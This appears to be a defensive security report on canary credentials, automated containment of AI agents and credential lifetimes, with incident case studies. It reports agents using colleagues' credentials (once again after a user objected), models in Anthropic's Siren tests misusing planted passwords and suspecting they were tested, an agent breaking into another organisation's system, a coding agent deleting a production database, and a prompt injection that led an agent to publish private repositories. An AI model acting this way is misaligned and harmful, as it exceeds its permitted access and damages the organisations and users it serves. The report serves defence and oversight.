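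AI agents may cause more false alarms than ordinary programs because they look for ways around obstacles. A legitimate agent took the bait in Ghifiardi's experiment, and a coding agent used a colleague's credential in a few of Lim and Neo's sessions. In one of these sessions, the user objected and wanted the resulting code proposal closed, and the agent used the colleague's account again to close it.

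Anthropic has tested its own models with a set of traps called Siren. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes 26 simulated environments, each with a deliberate weakness and something tempting outside, such as a file of passwords. The models received routine tasks. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, some could not be finished without leaving the environment.

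| Model | Scenarios in which it misused what it found |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| The four newest models | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The newest models looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. As with Microsoft's decoy accounts, looking was much more common than using, so a canary that alerts when something merely reads it is a poor trigger for automatic containment. In a typical case of misuse, the agent read a credential and ran a command with it, believing its task allowed this. When the researchers described the environment and its rules in the instructions, the newest models went outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer.

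Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. But in 43% to 67% of scenarios, the newest models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and this may have made them behave better.

Monitoring of real use gives a lower figure. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a session had 50 completions (single responses from the model) and the incidents were spread evenly, up to about 1 session in 200 would contain an incident. Most incidents would probably not involve a planted credential, so the rate of canary hits should be lower. None of these sources measures how often harmless agents hit canaries in everyday use.

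### What a hit means when compromises are rare

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if real compromises are rarer. Let q be the share of sessions that are compromised, s the share of compromised sessions that use the canary, and f the share of harmless sessions that use it. The probability that a hit means a compromise is

p = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f).

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is compromised and 95% of compromised sessions use the canary. The 95% matches Ghifiardi's 19 of 20 sessions. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, all 59 attacking runs touched a canary, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as low as about 95%. Agents with a narrower goal might touch canaries less often.

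A million sessions would then include 100 compromised ones, which would produce 95 hits. The number of false hits depends on the harmless agents:

| Harmless sessions that use the canary | True hits | False hits | Chance that a hit means compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10 | 90% |

In the first row, 99.9% of harmless sessions never use the canary. A vendor could truthfully call that a near-zero false-positive rate, yet 91% of the alarms are false. The result is just as sensitive to the share of sessions that are compromised, which few companies know. If 1 session in 1,000 were compromised instead, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 9% to 49%.

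Lim and Neo's results suggest what false alarm rate a company with coding agents might see. Suppose 1 harmless session in 100 has its own login rejected while a canary is within reach, and 1% to 6% of those sessions use the canary, as in the tests. Then 1 to 6 in every 10,000 harmless sessions would trigger an alert, and 14% to 49% of all alerts would indicate a real compromise.

Software can improve on these figures almost instantly by checking where each hit came from. Suppose 60% of hits by compromised sessions come from an unknown network, compared with 2% of hits by harmless ones. A hit from an unknown network then multiplies the odds of compromise by 30, which raises the 9% in the first row to 74%. A hit from the session's own machine lowers the 9% to about 4%.

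A hit on a second canary adds less evidence of theft than it seems to, because an agent that tries every credential it finds will use both canaries whether it is trying to steal or just persisting with its task.

### When acting at once is worth the risk

Let B be the harm that the defender avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of locking out a harmless agent. Acting at once gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average if

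pB > (1 − p)C.

Rearranging gives the decision rule: act at once if

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose B is $50,000. If locking out one session by mistake costs $5,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 55,000, or about 9%. If the response would disable a production role that many sessions share, and a mistake would cost $200,000, the threshold is 80%. Applying both to the earlier rates gives the average result per hit:

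| Chance that a hit means compromise | Lock out one session at once | Disable the shared role at once |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Loses about $200 | Loses about $178,000 |
| 49% | Gains about $22,000 | Loses about $78,000 |
| 90% | Gains about $45,000 | Gains about $26,000 |

Locking out one session does about as much good as harm in the worst row, and more good than harm in the others. Disabling the shared role does more good than harm only when false alarms are very rare.

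Even the 90% row overstates the case for disabling the role, because it leaves out other measures that would reduce the harm. If pausing the suspect session prevents $45,000 of the $50,000 in harm, disabling the role prevents only the remaining $5,000, and the threshold for disabling it becomes 200,000 / 205,000, or about 98%. The automated response should therefore usually wait for a person before disabling the shared role, unless the intruder has copied the role's credentials and pausing the session would prevent little of the harm.

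The response can act with much less certainty when a mistake would cost less. If a mistaken short pause costs $500, the threshold falls to about 1%, and every row in the table exceeds it.

B also depends on when the hit occurs. When an analyst can respond within two minutes, automation prevents at most two minutes of damage. At night or on a Sunday it may prevent an hour's worth, so the same hit can justify an automatic lock-out then but not on a Monday morning.

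Any hit that would lead to serious damage should count towards p, even if the agent's motive is harmless. SecurityWeek reports an incident involving Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody had hijacked. The agent was doing a hacking exercise in an environment that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. It entered another organisation's system, which it believed was part of the exercise, and used a password stored there to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials and changed account settings. If that password had been a canary, stopping the agent at once would have been right, even though a reviewer could have called the cause an honest mistake.

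### Setting off canaries on purpose

An automatic response gives intruders a new way to stop a company's agents. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each with its own canary, and an intruder finds a log containing all 200 canaries. The intruder could get every agent locked out by trying each canary from a rented server. A more careful intruder might lock out only the agent that checks payments for fraud, shortly before sending a fraudulent payment. Hostile text on a web page could also trigger lockouts by telling many agents to use their own canaries.

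*The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) studies a similar attack on honeywords, which are fake passwords that a website stores beside each user's real one. The attacker knows a user's real password and the method that generated the fake ones, but has not broken into the site. The attacker can make up to β login attempts and causes a false alarm if at least α of them use honeywords. Raising α makes false alarms harder to cause, but it also lets someone who has stolen the site's stored passwords try more honeywords unnoticed.

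Choosing honeywords creates a similar conflict, because those that resemble the real password are better at fooling a thief but easier to guess. Huang and colleagues found no existing method that handled both problems well for passwords that users choose themselves. A randomly generated canary key avoids most of this difficulty because nobody can realistically guess it. An intruder has to obtain it from somewhere, so the alarm shows that the canary has leaked even when it wrongly implicates the agent.

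No documented case appears to exist of an intruder setting off canaries to shut down legitimate agents. That is only mildly reassuring, since few companies have contained agents automatically for long, and a victim might record the attack as an ordinary false alarm. Honeywords offer little practical experience either, because no major login platform has adopted them in more than a decade, according to Das and Kundu (2025) in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*. The closest precedent is the malware that deletes files when a token stops working, because its makers also relied on defenders reacting predictably.

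Several safeguards limit what an intruder can achieve this way:

- Authenticated alerts prevent forgery, though an intruder who really uses a stolen canary still produces a genuine alert.
- Per-session scope means that each stolen canary can stop only one session. A canary shared by 40 agents should never lock out all 40 automatically.
- A rate limit caps the number of automatic lock-outs. With a limit of ten an hour, the attack on 200 agents would cost $50,000 in the first hour instead of $1 million, at $5,000 per session.
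- Automatic expiry ends a block after a set time, such as the 15 minutes in Ghifiardi's experiment, unless staff extend it. If each canary can cause only one block, the intruder needs a new canary to cause another.
- Protected emergency accounts let staff undo a mass lock-out. The response software cannot disable them, no agent can use them, and every login pages the whole security team.

The rate limit and the expiry also help real intruders. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a strict limit of ten lock-outs an hour would have left nearly all of them running. Once the software reaches its limit, it should switch to a less disruptive step, such as pausing further suspect sessions for five minutes, and page two people. Expiry suits blocks that rest on weak evidence, but if the session's real credentials have also appeared on an unknown network, the block should stay until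 a person lifts it.

### Which actions need approval

Obsidian Security's *Autonomous Remediation for AI Agents* (2026) suggests three levels of response: send an alert, propose an action and wait for approval, or act at once. A rule may act at once only if its trigger is clear-cut and its action affects a single agent, token, tool call or connection. The action should also be easy to reverse. Disabling a person's account or a company-wide connection always requires approval.

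Services generally can't restore a revoked token, and the user may have to authorise the program again, although Obsidian counts revocation as reversible. Pausing a session or attaching a deny policy is easier to undo.

The policy below applies the same idea to canary hits and adds a second approver for actions that could stop much of a business:

| Action | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Page staff and save logs | None | Interrupts no work |
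| Pause the session and cut its network | None | Stops one session |
| Deny the session's own cloud access | None, once the session is isolated | Affects no other session |
| Revoke tokens that only this session holds | None, once the session is isolated | Staff can issue new ones |
| Disable a role that a few sessions share | One person | Stops harmless sessions too |
| Disable an employee's login | One person | Stops the employee's own work |
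| Disable a shared production role | Two people | Could interrupt service to customers |
| Attach an untested policy to the whole organisation | Two people | Could lock out the responders |
| Delete a machine, an account or evidence | Two people | Nobody can undo it |
| Restore a quarantined agent | Two people | One person may act too early or under pressure |

Any hit on a canary key should trigger the first four actions. Canaries more prone to false alarms, such as fake web addresses, should trigger only the first action unless other evidence supports the alert.

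Two-person approval needs an exception for emergencies. If an intruder is deleting production data and waiting would cost $2 million, the threshold for disabling the production role falls from 80% to about 9%. One person should then be able to act alone, and a second should review the decision immediately afterwards.

The policy must also specify what happens when nobody answers. A reasonable default is to keep the session paused and continue paging. The software should disable a shared role without human approval only if new evidence, such as a request from an unknown network, shows that an intruder is using it.

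Obsidian recommends starting every rule at the approval level and letting it act alone only after it has proved reliable, which can take months. If n harmless sessions produce no false hits, the true rate of false hits is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 harmless session in 10,000 uses the canary therefore takes about 30,000 sessions without a false hit, or about a month for a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 sessions, or about ten months.

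Changing the model can make those records useless. In the Siren tests, Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found at least 16 times as often as the newest models. After the model changes, staff should return the more disruptive rules to the approval level and start counting again. Pausing one session can remain automatic, because it is worthwhile even when most hits are false.

### Protecting the response system

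Software that can pause any machine and disable any role is a valuable target. An intruder who controlled it could shut down every agent without touching a canary, or release an agent that staff had contained. Grafana Labs also warns that defenders can no longer see any hits if someone compromises the system that monitors canaries.

The first protection is to give the software as few permissions as possible. DevToCash's *Build a Secret Leak Triage Agent* (2026), a tutorial for a program that deals with leaked AWS keys, gives the program only one permission to change anything in AWS. The program can deactivate a key when a fixed rule applies, but it cannot create or delete keys. However, AWS uses the same permission for reactivating keys, so an intruder with control of the program could turn a disabled key back on.

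Permission to write policies is much more dangerous. The response needs to attach a deny policy to the agent's role, but software allowed to write any policy could also give that role full access. AWS lets an administrator restrict software to attaching particular named policies, and a policy that denies every action is enough for basic containment. The issue-time policy is harder because its cut-off changes with each incident. A small separate program can write it, accepting only a role name from an approved list as input and setting the time itself.

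A language model should not decide whether to contain an agent. Some of the text in an alert comes from whoever used the canary, including the name the calling program reports, so an intruder could put instructions for the model there. The DevToCash program uses a model to judge whether a leaked string is a real credential or a placeholder. Ordinary code then checks whether the credential still works, and the secret never enters the model's prompt. A canary response can similarly use a model to summarise the evidence for staff while fixed rules control access.

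Obsidian would give each automatic rule a named owner and allow only authorised people to change it. Every action leaves a signed record of the evidence, the rule and how to reverse the action. Changing a rule should require the same two approvals as disabling a production role, because an intruder who could edit the rules might exempt one agent from containment or lock out every agent.

Staff can also plant a canary credential among the response system's settings. Any use of it should page them through a separate channel but trigger no other automatic action, because an intruder may control the software that would carry out the response.

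## How far do short credential lifetimes limit the damage?

Revocation works only if a person or a program notices the theft, whereas a credential with an expiry time stops working on schedule even if the thief never touches a canary or the revocation request fails. How much damage this prevents depends on how long the defender would otherwise take to revoke the credential and how quickly the thief acts.

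### A stolen credential that the thief cannot renew

Let L be the credential lifetime and D the time from the theft until revocation takes effect. Then D = h + R, where h is the thief's delay before using the canary and R is the response delay. The thief loses access at revocation or expiry, whichever comes first.

Suppose the theft is equally likely to happen at any moment of the credential's life. The chance that the credential is still unexpired x minutes after the theft is then 1 − x/L. Adding up this chance over the D minutes before revocation gives the mean exposure, which is the average time for which the thief can use the credential:

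∫₀ᴰ (1 − x/L) dx = D − D²/(2L), when D is at most L.

If D is longer than L, the credential always expires before the defender revokes it, and the mean exposure is L/2.

| Credential lifetime | Revoked after 5 minutes | Revoked after 25 minutes | Revoked after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.2 min | 7.5 min | 7.5 min |
| 1 hour | 4.8 min | 19.8 min | 30 min |
| 12 hours | 5.0 min | 24.6 min | 6 hours |
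| No expiry | 5 min | 25 min | 1 week |

The 25-minute column applies when a thief tries an AWS canary about nine minutes after the theft and a person decides how to respond. The five-minute column requires an automatic response and a canary that alerts quickly. In that case, cutting the credential lifetime from 12 hours to 15 minutes shortens the thief's access by 49 seconds on average. If nobody notices the theft for a week, the same cut shortens it by nearly six hours.

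Short lifetimes therefore matter most when detection is slow or absent, and some thieves won't trigger even a good canary. Suppose the response stops nine thefts in ten after five minutes, and the tenth goes unnoticed for a week. The mean exposure is about 17 hours for a key that never expires, 40 minutes for a 12-hour credential, 7 minutes for a one-hour credential and 4.5 minutes for a 15-minute one. Most of the reduction comes from replacing permanent keys, and shortening lifetimes below an hour adds little.

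Self-contained tokens are an exception. Unless services check them with the issuer, the last column of the table applies however fast the response is.

The formula can also underestimate exposure. A thief who copies a credential just after it is issued has its whole lifetime to use it. Many programs also replace their credentials before they expire, and the library that Mogull tested did so 15 minutes early. An agent using that library with one-hour credentials always holds one with at least 15 minutes left, so expiry does not shorten the exposure if the response takes five minutes. If the response takes 25 minutes, early replacement raises the mean exposure from 19.8 to 23.9 minutes.

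### Leaked keys that keep working

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracked credentials that the company had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. At that pace, half of the remaining valid credentials would still work seven or eight years later. Credentials that leaked more recently were more likely to still work, with 77% of those from 2025 still valid. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear that replacing a key will cause an outage in something important that depends on it.

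GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, but academic researchers found much the same on websites. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million sites and found 1,748 working credentials, mostly in the JavaScript files that browsers download. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months. The average for all leaks is probably lower, because the sample excluded keys that owners had already revoked.

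The researchers then emailed the owners. Two weeks later, half of the exposed credentials had disappeared from the websites, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. After almost six months, that number had fallen by 44%. Deleting a key from a page doesn't protect an owner who leaves the key active, since thieves and web archives may already have copies.

A warning can also reach someone who doesn't act on it. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that GitGuardian alerted an employee of the AI company xAI on 2 March 2025 to an exposed key for the company's models. xAI appeared to have trained some of these models on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The key still worked on 30 April. A seven-day key would have expired by 9 March, whatever the employee did.

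GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced such a limit for the package registry npm. New tokens with permission to publish would last seven days by default instead of 30, and at most 90 days, where there had been no maximum. By the formula, a thief who steals a token unnoticed gets an average of 3.5 days of access from a seven-day token and 45 days from a 90-day token. Both lifetimes are far too long to stop a worm, but they prevent a forgotten token from working for years.

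### The key stolen from METR

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the theft of a permanent key. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal Amazon server that was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its model provider's key, and got it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the provider had given METR for free.

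METR was slow to notice because its evaluations regularly use huge amounts of text and produce many spurious errors. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding usage limits. There was also no bill to attract attention, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key at the time.

Assuming a steady rate, the attacker was spending about $1,200 an hour. A one-hour key, stolen at a random moment and never renewed, would have cost about $600 on average, and a 12-hour key about $7,000. But the attacker had also added an SSH key to the server, which allowed later logins. If METR had delivered a new model key to that server every hour, the attacker could have collected each one.

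The key's narrow permissions did limit the damage, because it gave access only to public models. METR kept its credentials for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards behind separate barriers, and the researcher had no access to those credentials. METR has since shortened credential lifetimes, reduced permissions and added spending alerts where providers allow them.

### Thieves who can get another credential

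If the thief can renew the credential, its lifetime no longer limits how long they have access. Access continues until the defender blocks renewal and the last credential expires. If credentials last one hour and the defender blocks renewal 25 minutes after the theft, a thief who renewed just before the block has access for up to 85 minutes in total, unless the defender also revokes existing credentials.

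The credential used to obtain new tokens matters more than the tokens themselves. Python's package registry, PyPI, for example, issues publishing tokens that expire within 15 minutes. A program gets one by presenting an identity token from the service that runs its build. PyPI warns that an attacker who intercepts the identity token can generate publishing tokens until the identity token expires.

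AWS roles have a similar weakness. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a program can request a session as short as 15 minutes, but an administrator cannot set a role's maximum below one hour. AWS's *Update settings for a role* adds that anyone who takes on the role can request a longer session, up to that maximum. If the maximum is 12 hours, an intruder who can make the request directly will ask for all 12, and a 15-minute setting in the agent's own software provides no protection.

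An intruder may also be able to start the program that obtains the credentials. According to Unit 42, in June 2026 an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, added malicious code to several of the company's repositories and triggered their automated workflows. The workflows requested short-lived identity tokens in the normal way and published at least 32 infected packages. The attacker could keep getting new tokens for as long as they controlled the account.

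Replacing refresh tokens at each use makes them safer. Under the design in *NEBULA* (2026), a program that renews its access gets a new refresh token, and the old one becomes invalid. If anyone presents the old one again, this indicates that two parties hold copies, so the issuer revokes every token descended from it. While the agent is active, this limits a thief's access to about one access-token lifetime. If the agent has stopped renewing, replacing tokens does not shorten the thief's access.

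Automatic containment can prevent this detection. If a thief has already used the stolen refresh token and the response pauses the agent, the agent will never present its old token. The issuer then never detects that there were two copies, and the thief can keep renewing. The response has to revoke the refresh token itself rather than rely on the issuer to detect the reuse.

A thief who has stolen the issuer's signing key, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, can forge tokens and choose their expiry dates without needing to renew anything.

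### How 84 malicious packages appeared in six minutes

The TanStack compromise of May 2026 involved credentials that were meant to be too short-lived to steal. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts packages from an approved workflow without a stored token. The machine running the workflow obtains a signed identity token naming the repository and workflow, and npm allows the publication if the token matches the maintainers' settings. GitHub's launch announcement, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), said that such credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

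TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how the attacker got around this on 11 May:

1. The attacker proposed a code change. A workflow that measured package sizes used the same `pull_request_target` trigger as Grafana Labs' vulnerable workflow, and it ran the attacker's code automatically.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's release workflow also used. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.
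3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. The release workflow started, loaded the cache and ran the planted files.
4. The malware read the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to send infected packages straight to npm.

The release workflow's tests failed, so its own publishing step never ran. npm still accepted the packages because the identity token was genuine. It received one version of each of 42 packages at 19:20:39 UTC and a second version of each at 19:26:14, after another accepted change started the workflow again. The publishing spanned about six minutes, but most of that was a pause between the two bursts, and npm recorded about half of the 84 versions in a single second.

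A shorter lifetime would have made no difference, because the malware used each identity token almost immediately after obtaining it. The formula also assumes that theft happens at a random time, but the malware was already running on the machine when the token appeared.

A fast response could have prevented the second burst, though, which came 5 minutes and 35 seconds after the first. With an alarm for npm packages published outside the normal release step, a 41-second response would have had time to remove the publishing permission. TanStack had no alarm on its own releases. It says an outside researcher detected the attack "within 20 minutes", but its timeline shows the report arriving at about 19:50, some 29 minutes after the first burst and 24 after the second.

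The damage continued even after the attacker lost access. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so the infected versions remained available for hours until npm's staff removed them.

Unit 42 says the publishing permission covered the whole repository, while TanStack says it was limited to the release workflow on the main branch. TanStack's version seems more likely, since npm requires a workflow's filename in these settings. The narrower limit would not have helped, because the malware ran inside the approved workflow, where TanStack notes that any code path could obtain a publishing token. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports the same complaint from developers, who pointed out that one hijacked workflow can publish every package tied to its repository.

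Trusted publishing still had some benefit. The attacker stole no lasting npm token from TanStack, so there was none to use or sell later. The publishing permission also covered one repository, which probably explains why only 42 of TanStack's 295 packages were infected. By contrast, Unit 42 reports that an attacker with a stolen maintainer account published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour on 19 May, in a later wave of the same campaign.

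npm's documentation continues to describe the tokens as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused", which the attack disproved.

### Narrow permissions

A time limit cannot help once a thief has taken everything the credential can reach. If a thief copies 1,000 customer records a second and nobody notices, the same formula gives the average number of records lost, with D now meaning the time the thief needs to copy every record within reach.

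| Credential lifetime | Credential can read 1,000,000 records | Credential can read 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 988,000 lost | 10,000 lost |
| 1 hour | 861,000 lost | 10,000 lost |
| 15 minutes | 450,000 lost | 9,900 lost |
| 5 minutes | 150,000 lost | 9,800 lost |

Cutting the broad credential's lifetime from 12 hours to five minutes reduces the loss by about 85%. Limiting the agent's access to the 10,000 records it needs reduces the loss by at least 93% at every lifetime. With access that narrow, the lifetime hardly matters, because a thief needs only ten seconds to take all the records.

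Destruction can be even faster. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, writes that a single request to Railway, its hosting provider, deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. Railway (2026) says the agent used a long-lived, account-wide token it had found on a developer's machine. Even a 15-minute token would have lasted long enough, and the fastest response in the earlier comparison takes 41 seconds.

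A token without permission to delete databases would have prevented this, and so would a delay before the deletion became final. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that its dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to both. In the earlier condition h + R < d, an undo period makes d much longer, so even a slow human response arrives in time. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Railway later recovered the database.

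Many real credentials give far more access than any one task needs. Demir and colleagues found that the 119 working GitHub tokens in their sample together gave write access to 9,720 repositories, and one token alone covered 3,496. If each token had been limited to a single repository, the total could not have exceeded 119.

Agents' tools have the same problem. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) finds that A2A, a protocol through which agents communicate with each other, sets no strict expiry for tokens used in sensitive operations, and that its tokens typically allow more than the agent's work requires.

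Ganesan also describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious issue report in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token gave it access to every repository the user could open. Nobody had to steal the token, so neither a short lifetime nor a canary key would necessarily have helped.

A defender can narrow an AWS role's permissions for one task by adding a session policy when requesting the credentials. AWS grants only what the role and the session policy both allow. If the role can read 200 storage buckets and the session policy allows only one, the session can read only that one. The software that launches the agent should make this request and give the agent only the resulting credentials, because an agent that can request the role itself could omit the session policy.

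Another way to narrow a credential is to bind it to a secret key in the machine's hardware, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it on another machine. Ganesan's design does this and also has a person sign a list of the services and actions allowed to each agent. A hijacked agent could still misuse the services on its list, and Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the design.

npm now offers a permission that lets a workflow submit a package release but not make it public. A maintainer has to approve each release with a second login factor. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), which recommends this setting, new configurations allow direct publishing only if the owner opts in, and maintainers can't approve a release until a malware scan has finished. Under this setting, the May attack would have left 84 packages waiting for approval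 after a failed build, which a maintainer would probably have found strange. An attacker who waited for a real release might still have got an infected package approved. Configurations from before 20 May 2026 continue to publish directly unless their owners change them.

### What frequent renewal costs

If N agents each renew one credential every L seconds, the issuer receives N/L requests per second. The table shows this rate for 10,000 agents and how many of them would lose access during a 20-minute outage of the issuer, assuming that they renew exactly at expiry and at evenly spread times.

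| Credential lifetime | Renewals per second | Agents stopped by a 20-minute outage | Mean exposure if nobody notices a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33 | All | 2.5 min |
| 15 minutes | 11 | All | 7.5 min |
| 1 hour | 3 | 33% | 30 min |
| 12 hours | 0.2 | 3% | 6 hours |

A large issuer can handle thirty-three requests a second, but the load is five times as high if each agent holds five temporary credentials. *SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, also describes the need for a validity period short enough to stand in for revocation but long enough that replacements don't overburden the issuer.

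Dependence on the issuer is usually the bigger drawback. With five-minute credentials, every agent stops within five minutes of the issuer going down, possibly halfway through a payment or a database change. When the issuer recovers, all 10,000 agents may request new credentials at once and overload it again, so each agent should wait a random time before retrying.

Renewing early gives agents some protection from outages. Agents that renew halfway through a one-hour lifetime always have at least 30 minutes left, so a 20-minute outage stops none of them. But this doubles the request rate to nearly six a second and lengthens the average exposure after an unnoticed theft from 30 to 45 minutes.

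Some outages last longer than any sensible margin. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes three periods of trouble with Amazon's database service and other systems over about 14.5 hours in October 2025. If a credential issuer failed for that long, even agents with 12-hour credentials would stop working. A company whose agents do urgent work needs a second issuer in another region, or a way for staff to take over.

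One hour is a reasonable default credential lifetime for an agent with narrow permissions and a fast automatic response. Lifetimes of five to 15 minutes are worth the drawbacks for self-contained tokens that the defender cannot revoke. For credentials that can publish software or delete data, human approval or an undo period limits the damage more than a shorter lifetime does.

Frequent renewal also complicates the investigation. An eight-hour session with five-minute credentials uses 96 of them, and investigators have to be able to confirm from the logs that all 96 belonged to the same agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a permanent identity record for each agent, with short-lived, narrow permissions issued under it. If the record also lists the session's canary, responders can trace an alert from that canary to every credential the session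 has held.
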